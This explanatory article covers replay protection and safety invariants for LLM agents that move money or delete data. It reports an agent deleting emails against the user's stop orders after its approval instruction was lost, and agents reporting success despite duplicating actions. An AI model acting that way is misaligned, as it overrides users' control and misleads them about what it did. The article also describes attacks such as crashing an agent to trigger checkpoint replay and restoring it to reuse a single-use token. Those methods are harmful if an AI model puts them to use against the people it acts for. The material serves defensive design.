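# Replay protection and safety invariants for AI agents that act in the real world

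## Authorisation, replay and invariants: the ideas needed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so its output can move money, delete files, send messages or install a new version of a program. Many of these actions need someone's permission first. Replay protection prevents one permission from producing more actions than the person allowed. A safety invariant is a rule that states such a limit exactly, so that a program can check it. Both ideas are older than language models, but agents make them harder to apply because an agent retries, changes its plan, hands work to other agents and resumes after a crash, and at each of these points it may request an action that has already happened.

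A user tells an agent to pay Bob $500 and approves the payment once, on screen. The bank receives the request and moves the money, but its acknowledgement is lost on the way back. The payment looks unfinished to the agent, so the agent requests it again and the bank pays again, giving Bob $1,000 in total. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case, without Bob's name, to introduce a failure that needs neither an attacker nor a broken signature.

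### Decision, token, call and effect

It is hard to say what went wrong here as long as "the payment" stands for four different things.

An authorisation here is a principal's decision to allow a particular action a stated number of times. The principal is whoever has the right to decide, which in the example is the user. The stated number is the budget, written b, and for Bob's money b is 1. A token is a digital object, such as a signed mandate or an access token, that the agent presents as proof of the decision. The tool call is the request itself, consisting of a tool's name and its arguments, roughly "transfer, $500, Bob". The effect is the change at the receiving service, the outside system that carries out the action. In the example, the receiving service is the bank, and the effect is $500 leaving the user's account.

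In the ordinary case there is one of each, which is why people rarely bother to separate them. The numbers come apart as soon as something fails:

| What happened | Decisions | Tokens | Calls | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank pays and the acknowledgement arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first request never reaches the bank; the agent tries again with a new token | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The bank pays, the acknowledgement goes missing; the agent tries again with a new token | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
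| The user approves two separate payments of $500 to Bob | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The double payment and the two legitimate payments differ only in the number of decisions behind them. A bank sees tokens, calls and effects, so unless the token carries something that links it to a decision, the bank cannot tell a mistaken double payment from two intended payments by a customer who owed Bob $1,000. The agent knows about the decision, the tokens and the calls, but it cannot tell a harmless retry from a harmful one, because they differ only in their effects at the bank, which it cannot see.

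### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a runtime, a program that passes messages between the model and the outside world. At each step, the model reads its context, which consists of the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier calls, and proposes a call. In the arrangement that Xu and colleagues describe, the runtime checks the proposal against trusted information, including the user's task, the origin of the data in the call, the identity of the parties and the organisation's policy. If the proposal passes, the runtime issues a token and sends the call. The bank carries out the call and returns a result, which the runtime adds to the context before the model proposes the next step.

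The weakest part of the loop is the service's reply to the agent. A service may carry out a request before it replies, after the agent has stopped waiting, only partly, more than once, or never. As Li (2026) notes in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, software that sends a request over a network cannot distinguish a lost request from a lost acknowledgement. The same timeout message enters the model's context in both cases. The agent's final message to the user is not a reliable check either, since agents in Li's experiments reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

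Agents already run this loop with real money. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had made live purchases at independent European merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com, with cards from more than 30 issuers. Visa says each transaction is linked to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a virtual card that Mastercard introduced in September. A person can give the card to an agent, which may then buy things online without asking before each purchase. The cardholder can cap the spending, limit the agent to certain retailers or require approval for every checkout.

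A capped card gives standing permission for many purchases, while approval at checkout gives permission for one. Shoppers seem to prefer approving each purchase for now. Sataua cites a survey, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which only 7% of US and UK consumers who buy fashion items would let an assistant purchase without approval under conditions set beforehand. So the budget of one in Bob's case is realistic.

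Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also records who authorised the agent and what the agent may buy. This record should help in a dispute over the wrong pair of shoes. It helps less with Bob, because a record of the decision alone looks the same after one payment as after two. Agentic payments also leave behind mandates, identity credentials, transaction records and activity logs, and according to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, the practical difficulty lies in linking these to one specific transaction. In the terms above, this means tracing an effect back through a call and a token to a decision.

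### Replay, and why a signature does not stop it

Cryptographers have long studied the problem of a valid request that arrives twice. Syverson's 1994 paper *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, begins with the example of a funds transfer. Ann signs a request with a key that only she knows and sends it to a machine, which checks the signature and moves the money. Eve, who is eavesdropping, copies the signed request and sends the copy later. Although she cannot produce Ann's signature herself, she only has to guess which of the messages she overheard was the transfer.

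A digital signature lets the machine check that the holder of a certain key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. Both are still true when Eve sends a copy, so a machine that checks only signatures will pay for every copy.

From here on, replay means a second use of a valid message, token or authorisation meant for one use only. Syverson's definition is broader, covering any later use of a captured message or part of one. It includes cases where the attacker blocked the original, so the late copy is the first one the recipient sees. For payments, the narrower sense is usually the one that matters, because the harm is the extra transfer.

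The machine lacks a way to establish freshness, the property that a message was made recently, or for this exchange, and has not been used before. The usual tool is a nonce, a value that the recipient accepts only once. If Ann puts a nonce inside the signed request and the machine records the nonces it has accepted, it will reject Eve's copy, because she cannot change the nonce without invalidating the signature. The number on a paper cheque serves much the same purpose. A timestamp establishes only part of freshness, since a copy sent one second after the original is recent but still a replay.

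Binding a token ties it to particular details, such as the action, amount, recipient, holder or task, so that it is invalid for any others. Without binding, someone who obtained the token for Bob's $500 might use it to pay Eve. Binding does not prevent the double payment in the running example, because the second transfer has the same amount, recipient, holder and task as the first.

### A thief, a rightful holder and a new token

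One decision can lead to two payments in three ways, and a defence against one of them may leave the others open.

A thief may copy the token and present it. This is Eve's attack, which security engineers have worked on for decades. Binding the token to its holder helps, and so does using a nonce.

The rightful holder may also present the same token twice, as when an agent gets no reply and sends its request again. Syverson's "penetrator" comes close to covering this case, since it can be an outsider or a legitimate user who misuses the system, but an agent that retries after a timeout is not misusing anything on purpose. Binding the token to its holder does not prevent this replay, because the rightful holder is the one sending it. A nonce still works because the bank refuses a token it has already seen.

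After the refusal, however, the agent's runtime can still request another token from the program that issues them, as it does in Xu and colleagues' version of the $500 example. The issuer has recorded that the first token is spent, but not that the user's decision is spent, so it creates a second token for the same decision. The second token has a genuine signature, a new nonce and the correct binding, and it passes every check that exposes the other two cases.

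Xu and colleagues call it semantic replay when one authorisation is used more often than it allows, even though every token presented is new. Their definition counts an issuer that hands out more permissions than the budget allows as a failure, even before any money moves. They list seven failures that can lead to excess use, and keeping track of spent tokens deals with only one of them, an old token presented again. Another happens earlier, when the record of the user's click on "approve" reaches the issuer twice and the issuer treats it as two approvals. Even a system that carefully counts authorisations then starts from the wrong number.

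### What a safety invariant is

In everyday terms, the rule that the double payment breaks is that no approval ever yields more payments than it allowed. A rule of this form is a safety invariant: a condition that must hold at every point of every trace, where a trace is the ordered record of an agent's approvals, tool calls and results. An observer who could see both the agent and the bank would write down the history of Bob's payment like this:

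1. The user approves one payment of $500 to Bob.
2. The runtime sends a call with the first token.
3. The bank pays Bob.
4. The agent's waiting time runs out with no answer.
5. The runtime sends a second call, with a second token.
6. The bank pays Bob again.

The rule holds up to the fifth entry and fails at the sixth, and nothing that happens later can repair this trace. Even if the bank returns the extra $500 the next day, the approval still produced two payments. Li grades agents similarly, counting a double charge even if it is later refunded.

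The rule also sets a maximum but no minimum, so an agent that never pays Bob satisfies it. Whoever designs a payment agent therefore also wants Bob to get his $500, and these two goals conflict whenever the outcome of a call is unknown.

### Why the rule has to sit outside the model

Writing such a rule into the model's instructions, such as "pay each invoice once" or "ask before deleting", is the easiest way to impose it but a poor way to ensure that it is never broken. Such instructions do change what models do, and capable models often check for an earlier payment before they retry, but a case from February 2026 shows one reason this is not enough.

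Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had connected an agent program named OpenClaw to her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don’t action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent program shortens a long context to fit the model, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting. Yue's screenshot shows her typing orders to stop over about three minutes while the commands continued, until she ran to the computer. All accounts of the case rest on her own, and they differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only a reported attempt to delete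 emails. The accounts agree that the agent acted after losing the approval rule, which existed only as text in the context.

A better memory would not solve the problem. In Bob's case, the model may remember the rule perfectly and still break it, because the context doesn't show whether the bank has paid. If two agents share the work, each one's context might not include the other's calls. Some of the text in a context also comes from web pages and emails that strangers wrote, possibly to provoke a repeated request.

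Companies that build payment agents have reached a similar conclusion about credentials. The British payments company GoCardless writes in *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026) that models can respond differently to the same input, so it cannot guarantee that a model will always capture consent correctly. It collects consent in its own form inside the chat window. The token that identifies the business never enters the agent's context, and the token for the payer's session goes to the form, not the agent.

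The equivalent for an invariant is a monitor, a program outside the model that checks each proposed call against the trace and can block it. A monitor keeps applying its rule however long the conversation gets, but it can still lack facts. The runtime never received the bank's acknowledgement, so its trace has no entry for the first payment. A monitor that counts confirmed payments would find none and allow the second call. One that counts calls already sent would block it, but then Bob would get nothing if the first request never arrived.

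### Three approaches to prevention

Protocol security, Syverson's field, uses nonces, expiry times and binding to make each token usable only once. Xu and colleagues instead want systems to count uses of the user's decision. They would keep the count in an authorisation ledger, a durable store that records each authorisation and how much of its budget has been used. A more general approach is to write formal rules over the whole trace and have a monitor enforce them. These rules can express limits other than counts, such as requiring software to run on a test system before it reaches customers.

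A single system can combine all of these, and the harder disagreements are about what each one assumes. Counting the uses of a decision requires a rule for when two calls are the same action, including when one names Bob and the other gives his account number. Someone must also decide what to promise the user when nobody knows whether the first payment went through. Every count also depends on records at the runtime, the token issuer or the bank, which someone must keep correctly and the others must trust.

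## How an LLM agent comes to use one authorisation twice

Many services that move money guard against accidental repeats. The client includes a reference number in its request, and the service records it. If the same number arrives again, the service returns its earlier response without paying again. This works only if the client reuses the number when it retries. A programmer can easily ensure this in an ordinary program by having it save the request before sending it and resend the saved copy after a failure.

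A language model writes its request from scratch each time it proposes a call. The second request to pay Bob might contain a different reference number, or a payment note that reads "October invoice" where the first read "invoice for October". A person would recognise both as the same payment, but a bank that looks for an identical request or a repeated reference number would treat them as two separate payments.

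### Why the second request differs

Some of the variation is intentional. A model produces text one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software around it normally picks one by a weighted random draw. Developers can switch off the draw by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the most probable fragment is always chosen. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that output can vary even then, because of rounding in the graphics chips that run the model. A chip rounds after each addition and does not always add the same numbers in the same order, so the probabilities shift very slightly between runs. If two fragments are almost equally probable, the shift can change which one is chosen, and the text then continues from a different fragment.

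The context has usually changed too, since by the time of a retry it contains an error message. The reference number is especially likely to change because it is meant to be different for each payment, so a model that treats the retry as a new attempt has a reason to make up a new one.

However, models do not always rewrite the number. In some of Li's experiments, every tool that changed something accepted an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the receiving service applies the action only once. When agents had sent a key with their first request and then repeated the request while the first was still on its way, they kept the key 432 times and changed it twice, for example by adding "-retry1". In another 56 cases, the first request had no key. So when the first request is still in the context and the tool's description explains what the key is for, these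 models copy the key reliably.

The way other text in the context labels a key can affect whether some models retry safely. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) told three OpenAI models that a call had timed out, gave them the valid key and explained what it guaranteed. In some runs it also showed them a second, invalid key, of the kind an agent might find in a log. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when there was no second key, and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. The other two models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes under any wording. The test covered four simulated software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may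 not carry over to payments.

### Retrying after a timeout

The double payment to Bob began with a timeout. In an ordinary program, the programmer decides in advance how to handle a timeout, including how long to wait and how many times to retry. In an agent, the model and the client library (the code that handles the model's network connection) can each retry independently.

The library that sends the agent's requests may retry one before the model receives any error. Li tested a library that retried up to three times after timeouts and server errors, as many do by default. With these retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Each time an acknowledgement was lost, the library made a duplicate payment before the model could check for an earlier one.

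The network can also deliver one request twice. The agent then receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check anything. Frontier models in Li's experiments ended up with a duplicate in 74% of such runs, and a more careful model would have done no better because it had no decision to make.

When the model decides whether to repeat an action, its decision can vary between runs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo and then email them. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned a server error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments to Alex, found the $200 and paid the other seven coworkers. In the other, it paid Alex again before checking. The extra $200 emptied the Venmo balance, so the agent paid the last coworker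 with the user's card. Both runs met all eleven of the task's requirements, and only a separate check for mishandled faults detected the duplicate payment.

Programmers can usually reproduce this kind of bug in ordinary software and correct the faulty line. An agent can act differently each time, so a developer who sees one careful run learns less about the next. When Li ran the same situation twice, the agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 82% of pairs. The final outcomes varied less. In a comparison of 868 repeated runs, 96% agreed on whether a duplicate occurred. This suggests that agents often reach the same result by different steps, and that the Venmo case is possible but not typical.

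### Replanning after an unclear result

A timeout gives the agent no information about the outcome, while other replies give it wrong or incomplete information. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, separate the response that the agent sees from the effect at the service. Besides timeouts, they describe three ways in which the two can come apart:

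- With delayed visibility, the bank has paid Bob but the list of payments does not show it yet. An agent that checks the list concludes that the payment failed.
- With partial success, the agent asks for several payments in one call and only some go through. The reply may still report success, or an error for the whole batch. Repeating the batch pays some people twice.
- With a stale conflict, another agent or program has changed the account since the agent last looked at it, so a call that made sense when the agent planned it now fails.

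An ordinary program responds to each reply as its programmer specified, but an agent can make a new plan with any tool available to it. If the transfer to Bob returns a vague "processing error", the agent might pay him by card instead, or guess that the amount was over a limit and send two transfers of $250. If the original transfer did go through, Bob has again received $1,000. Duplicate detection at the receiving service is unlikely to catch the repeat, because the new requests differ from the original and a card payment may not pass through the same bank.

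Checking for the effect of the first attempt before retrying lowers the risk of a duplicate, but how much depends on how current the service's records are. Li examined runs in which the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before retrying. Duplicates occurred in 0.8% of these runs when the records were always up to date and in 13.4% when new entries took time to appear.

### How often uncertainty leads to a repeat

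Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a high-risk action when its outcome is uncertain. They tested 282 actions, including payments, messages and changes to stored data, on models from three families. Each action was paired with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and every combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs (282 × 3 × 4 × 3). In 4,036 of these runs (39.8%), the agent proposed a call equivalent to the one it had already made.

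| What the agent faced | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The three model families had similar overall rates, between 36% and 44%. Xu and colleagues then passed the repeats to an issuer that tracked only used tokens. It refused the old token every time but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeats.

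These percentages do not show how often agents make duplicate payments in practice, because the experimenters caused the uncertainty in every run and gave each of the four outcomes equal weight. If, for illustration, one payment in 1,000 lost its acknowledgement and agents proposed 58% of those again, there would be about six repeated proposals per 10,000 payments. The runtime or the bank may still stop a repeated proposal before it becomes a second payment. Repeating a proposal after a timeout may also be correct, because the first request may never have arrived.

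Li's results look very different at first. Frontier models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs with a lost acknowledgement, while two weaker models did so in 18%. The two studies' results differ partly because Li counted effects at the service, whereas Xu and colleagues counted proposals. Li's agents could also usually look up whether the action had happened, and they were instructed to do everything exactly once. The instruction mattered most for weaker models. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate after faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 29% to 51% for weaker models and from 4% to 7% for frontier models.

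The advantage of frontier models mostly disappears when the first request is still on its way. The agent checks, correctly finds no payment and sends a second request, and then the first one arrives. Frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Together, the two studies suggest that a strong model with a reliable way to check will rarely repeat a completed payment, but neither supports relying on the model when a check cannot show what happened.

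### Delegating to a second agent

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent. Suppose the main agent asks a second one to pay Bob's invoice. The second agent pays but crashes before it reports back. The main agent sees the subtask as unfinished and either pays Bob itself or asks a third agent to. Each agent has requested the payment only once, so an instruction never to repeat a payment would not have stopped any of them.

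Agents often pass work to each other as prose instructions, whereas ordinary programs usually pass a structured record, such as an invoice with its own number. The second agent builds its request from the main agent's wording, and its context may lack the user's original approval and the calls made so far. Details that would identify the payment can be lost in the handover.

A system can also miss a repeated action when a different agent requests it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute an idempotency key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. This works when the program that computed the key retries, because it can send the same key again. But a second agent requesting the same payment would compute a different key because its identity is different. The first agent would also compute a different key if it reworded the payment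 note or proposed the call again after the time window had passed.

### Running several workers at once

Two workers can both pay the same invoice even when nothing fails. Each looks up Bob's invoice, finds it unpaid, and sends $500. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which step happens first. The same race can happen in ordinary software, but a programmer there can generally see in the code which operations might overlap. A model may propose several calls at once or start more workers during a task, so the overlap can differ from one run to the next.

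Payment tokens do not necessarily stop an agent from using one authorisation twice. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) studied the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which an agent presents a signed mandate to a merchant. They list aggressive retries and race conditions among the reasons a merchant may receive the same mandate several times before it expires. As they read it, the specification requires valid signatures and expiry times but does not require anyone to ensure that a mandate is used only once.

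A simulated verifier that checked only the signature and expiry time stopped none of the attempted replays, because it kept no record of mandates already used. The simulation shows what a minimal implementation of the specification would let through, but it does not show that payment companies run such systems.

### Returning to an earlier state

Checkpoint-restore means saving an agent's state and later returning the agent to it. Developers use it to recover from crashes, and users can use it to go back to an earlier point when an agent has made a mistake. The restored agent loses everything that entered its context after the checkpoint, but the effects of its actions outside the agent remain.

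Zheng and colleagues also use the example of a $500 transfer to Bob, but their Bob is dishonest and controls a service that confirms receipts. The framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer. The agent makes up a reference number and pays, then contacts Bob's service, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint. The agent's context now contains the instruction to pay Bob but no record of the payment, so the agent sends a new request with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier request with that number and pays again. Zheng and colleagues call this "action replay". Bob doesn't need access to the bank or anyone's password, and he could get another $500 each time he crashes the agent again.

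In one experiment, all ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten trials without one did. The researchers tested only one setup, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, with simulated services instead of a real bank. They conclude that the restore, rather than a general tendency of language models to repeat themselves, caused the duplicates.

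The result of zero duplicates in ten trials is compatible with the 39.8% that Xu and colleagues found, because the agents in the two studies had different information. Without a restore, the bank's confirmation was still in the context, so the agent had no uncertainty to resolve. Xu and colleagues deliberately removed that certainty. A restored agent differs from both because its context gives it no reason to suspect an earlier payment, so even a careful model may not check for one. The sample is also small, and its result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 26%.

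An ordinary program could make the same mistake. If it generates its reference number after the checkpoint, it will generate a new one after the restore, and the bank will pay twice. Some workflow software avoids this by recording random values and reusing them when it recovers. But according to Zheng and colleagues, existing protections of this kind rely on the rest of the program sending identical requests when it runs again. A restored model may change the wording or the amount, or take a different action.

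The second experiment concerned permission rather than payment. Zheng and colleagues imagine an employee who has an agent delete one customer's data after a manager approves it with a single-use token. The employee then returns the agent to the point just after it received the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it. Zheng and colleagues call this authority resurrection.

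The attack succeeded in both attempts when the service used stateless checking, which verifies only the token's signature and keeps no list of used tokens. With stateful checking, the service recorded which tokens had been used and refused every attempt. Two attempts are weak evidence for a success rate, but the outcome here follows almost directly from the design. The attack also required a token that wasn't bound to the first customer's data, since a bound token would have been invalid for anyone else's.

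### Taking a token from a log

In the remaining route, someone other than the agent uses the mandate. Developers log an agent's calls to diagnose failures, and a log entry may contain the complete request, including the signed mandate. Lan and colleagues describe how a person with access to the monitoring system could copy a mandate from the logs and present it before it expires. If the agent has already used that mandate and the receiving service keeps no record of its use, the user pays twice.

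Once a token enters a model's context, it can appear in any text the model produces, such as a summary or a message to another agent. Developers have good reason to store much of that text, because it may be their only way to work out why the model acted as it did. Ordinary programs also leak secrets into logs, but their programmers generally know which field holds the secret and can remove it. GoCardless avoids leaks through the model's text by keeping its tokens out of the model's context.

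Attackers already steal agents' tokens. In August 2025, they stole OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on someone's behalf, from Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft. Such tokens normally work many times until they expire or someone cancels them, so a thief who uses one has not necessarily exceeded any limit on its uses. The harm comes from the wrong party holding the token, and limiting the number of uses would only reduce that harm.

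### Problems reported in agent frameworks

Most developers build agents on a framework, a runtime that handles steps such as calling tools and saving checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues collected reports of repeated or leftover effects in 12 frameworks, as of March 2026. They found none that guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The table groups their findings by the route each one suggests.

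| Suggested route | Framework | Reports | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume or restore | LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again on resume |
| Resume or restore | Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after approval |
| Resume or restore | Google ADK | 4 | Outside changes remain after a rewind |
| Resume or restore | Cursor | 4 | Undo also reverts the work of other agents |
| Retry | n8n | 3 | Repeated charges |
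| Repeated incoming message | OpenClaw | 6 | The agent program processes a message twice |
| Several workers | OpenHands | 1 | Parallel agents make repeated commits |
| Several workers | LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice when a reply starts early |
| Unclear | CrewAI | 5 | A group of agents runs twice and resends emails |
| Unclear | AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
| Unclear | OpenAI Agents | 3 | Repeated function calls |
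| Unclear | Vercel AI | 1 | Repeated tool calls |

The counts are a poor basis for ranking the frameworks, because a popular product attracts more complaints and nobody knows how many runs went well. The reports also vary in seriousness. The LiveKit report that Zheng and colleagues cite is about duplicate requests to the language model, whose extra cost is a nuisance but which do not charge a customer twice. The n8n discussion is about duplicate charges through the payment company Stripe, which are much closer to Bob's case.

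Two of the cited cases resemble the attacks more directly. OpenClaw, the program that Summer Yue had connected to her email, issued a security advisory because someone could resend a message from a chat service and have OpenClaw process it again. If the message contained an instruction to pay, OpenClaw could pay twice. The other case involves Vault, a HashiCorp program that companies use to store secrets. In 2024, a user reported that restoring the database from a snapshot brought back a single-use token, which nobody could then revoke. That report did not involve an agent, so authority resurrection can already happen in ordinary infrastructure.

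LangGraph still behaves this way by design. Its programs are divided into steps called nodes. According to the documentation from LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, when an agent pauses to ask a person for approval and the person answers, the current node restarts from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If a node pays Bob and then asks the user about the next invoice, the user's answer triggers another payment to Bob. This happens even if the node doesn't involve a model. A pause that developers add for safety can therefore duplicate an action if they put it after that action in the same node.

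Anthony, a developer using version 1.1.2, described this problem in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum. He reported duplicate log entries and checks that his team wanted to run only once, and asked whether a node could detect that it was resuming. A reply said there was no supported way to do so and that running the code again was intentional. LangChain's current documentation, which covers features added in version 1.2.12, describes the same behaviour and tells developers to put payments and similar actions after the pause or in a separate node. It also warns that a node can repeat an action if it fails after the action takes effect but before the node finishes.

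## Making each token usable once: the countermeasures of protocol security

A bank can refuse a payment token it has already accepted, whatever the reason it was sent again. The agent may have timed out or returned to an old checkpoint, or a thief may have found the token in a log. This is the main attraction of treating repeated actions as a problem of protocol security. Nobody has to make the model more careful or wait for agent frameworks to improve, because the bank checks the token just before the money moves.

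The remedies are also well understood. Most are decades old, and their details are in RFCs (Requests for Comments), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards and advice. Lan and colleagues argue that payment systems should apply these remedies to agents at the moment of payment, instead of relying on a mandate having been valid when it was issued. They contrast such checks, which can establish definitively whether the bank has already accepted a token, with fraud detection, which estimates how suspicious a payment looks and therefore sometimes blocks a good payment or passes a bad one.

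### Why checking the message is not enough

Suppose the bank's checking program decides whether to accept a message using only the message and the bank's stored keys. It has to accept the user's genuine request the first time. A copy of the request gives the program the same input, so it accepts the copy too.

Adding more cryptography to V does not prevent replay. A longer key or a second signature makes forgery harder, but V will still accept a copy of any message it accepts. Randomness doesn't help either, because a program that rejected one message in ten at random would reject originals as often as copies.

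The bank therefore needs some input that differs between the two arrivals. It can record that it has accepted m, send the agent a challenge (a new value that the next message must contain), or use a clock to reject messages that are too old.

The bank can tell the first use from the second in every case only by remembering what has already been used. A clock doesn't help when two copies both arrive before the message expires, and if the bank makes the lifetime too short, it will reject originals too. Challenges also require memory, because the bank has to cross off each one once someone has answered it. Clocks and challenges are useful because they limit how much the bank must remember, and for how long.

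### Challenges and nonces

With a challenge, the bank picks a nonce and Ann includes it in the message she signs. The bank stores the nonce until Ann answers or the time runs out, and then deletes it. This requires an extra exchange of messages before each payment.

A nonce gives assurance only to the party that chose it, and only about the messages that depend on it. A protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 shows how easily designers can overlook this. In it, Ann and the bank want a session key, a temporary key for one conversation. Both trust a key server, and each already shares a long-term key with it.

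1. Ann sends the server her name, the bank's name and a nonce.
2. The server sends Ann an encrypted reply with her nonce, a new session key and a packet for the bank. The packet contains the session key and Ann's name, encrypted so that only the bank can read it.
3. Ann forwards the packet to the bank.
4. The bank sends Ann a nonce of its own, encrypted with the session key.
5. Ann subtracts one from the bank's nonce and returns the result, encrypted with the same key.

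Ann can tell from her nonce that the server's reply is new, but the bank can't tell whether the packet in step 3 is new, because nothing in it depends on a value that the bank chose. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco described an attack that exploits this in 1981. Suppose Eve recorded an old conversation and has since obtained its session key. She sends the bank the old packet. The bank replies with a new nonce encrypted with the old key, so Eve can read it, send the correct answer, and convince the bank that she is Ann.

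The bank's nonce proved that someone holding the session key was present, but not that the key was recent. To fix this, Denning and Sacco proposed that the server put a timestamp in the packet. A payment token can have the same weakness, since a new nonce in the token does not show that the user's approval is new.

### Timestamps

A timestamp avoids the extra exchange. The sender puts the time in the signed message, and the recipient rejects the message once it is too old. Copies sent before then still get through unless the recipient also keeps a list of recent messages.

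Kerberos, a login system used in many company networks, combines timestamps with a record of past messages. RFC 4120 (2005) gives five minutes as an example of how far apart the client's and server's clocks may be. Unless an application has its own replay protection, the server must remember every login message it has seen within that limit. If the limit is five minutes, a message dated five minutes ahead of the server's clock stays valid for ten minutes, so the server may need to remember it that long.

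A restart can erase this list. RFC 4120 therefore requires a server that has lost the list to refuse all requests until any message that might have been on it is too old to be accepted. An attacker who can set the server's clock back can also replay old messages, because their timestamps become valid again.

### Sequence numbers and sliding windows

If each sender numbers its messages, the recipient can store just the highest number it has received from each and refuse anything that isn't higher. This needs very little memory, but it rejects genuine messages that arrive out of order. If message 1000 arrives before message 999, the recipient will refuse 999.

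IPsec, a set of protocols that protects traffic between computers, solves this with a sliding window. The recipient stores the highest number it has accepted and a yes-or-no mark for each recent number. RFC 4303 (2005) recommends a window of 64. If the highest number is 1000, the oldest acceptable number is 1000 − 64 + 1 = 937, and there are three cases:

- The recipient rejects 936 and anything lower, because it no longer has a mark for those numbers.
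- It accepts a number from 937 to 1000 only if that number has no mark yet, and then marks it.
- It accepts a number above 1000 and moves the window. After 1003, for example, the window runs from 940 to 1003.

The recipient has to check that a message is genuine before moving the window. Otherwise, Eve could send a forged message numbered 5000, and the recipient would reject all the real ones that followed. The recipient also rejects a genuine message that arrives more than 63 numbers late, even though nobody has used it before.

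Sequence numbers fit agents poorly. Workers that share one key need to agree on the next number, or two of them may give different payments the number 1001 and the bank will refuse one. An agent restored from a checkpoint that includes the counter sends old numbers, and the bank refuses them even for new payments. If the developer keeps the counter outside the checkpoint and the restored agent pays Bob again, the second payment gets the next unused number and the bank accepts it.

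### Single-use codes and rotating tokens

The OAuth standard already has a credential that works only once. After a user logs in and gives permission, the authorisation server sends the program a short code, which the program exchanges for an access token. Under RFC 6749 (2012), the server must refuse a code that has already been used, and the recommended maximum lifetime is ten minutes. A second use suggests that someone stole the code, so the server should also cancel any tokens it issued for that code, where possible. The server therefore has to record whether each code has been used and which tokens it issued in exchange.

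Access tokens expire, and many programs use a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones. RFC 9700 (2025) describes refresh-token rotation, in which the server replaces the refresh token every time the program uses it. If the server receives the old refresh token again, either the program or a thief is using an outdated copy. The server can't tell which, so it cancels the current refresh token too, and the user has to log in again.

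An honest agent can easily trigger this alarm. Two workers may try to refresh the same token at once, or the server's reply may get lost, leaving the agent with only the old token. Some providers accept the old token for a short grace period, but a thief can use it during that period too. Rotation also doesn't limit how many payments an agent can make, because an access token normally works for any number of requests until it expires.

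### Proof of possession

With the remedies so far, whoever presents a token first can use it. Proof of possession also requires the sender to prove that they hold a particular secret key. RFC 9449 (2023) defines a version for OAuth called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. DPoP uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from data. If the data changes, the hash changes too.

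1. The agent's runtime creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends to the server that issues tokens.
2. The server puts a hash of the public key in the access token.
3. For each request, the runtime uses the private key to sign a short proof. The proof contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The bank checks that the key behind the proof matches the hash in the token.

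This works well against thieves, because someone who copies a token from a log can't sign a new proof for it. The tokens that attackers stole from Drift in 2025 would have been much less useful if each request had also required a private key that the attackers lacked.

A thief who copies the token and the proof together can still send both to the same address until the proof is too old. RFC 9449 requires servers to accept proofs only briefly, preferably for seconds or minutes. Servers can also record each proof's identifier and refuse repeats, but this is optional because several servers behind one address may not share a database. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains a payment's amount and recipient.

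None of this prevents the double payment to Bob, because the agent that repeats the payment rightfully holds the key. RFC 9449 requires a unique proof for each request, so a correctly written runtime signs a new one when it retries. The bank receives a valid proof with an identifier it has never seen.

In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) define "reusable authority" as the ability to cause more than one operation. They argue that tying a token to a key still leaves the agent with reusable authority, because the agent holds both.

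### Binding a token to one payment

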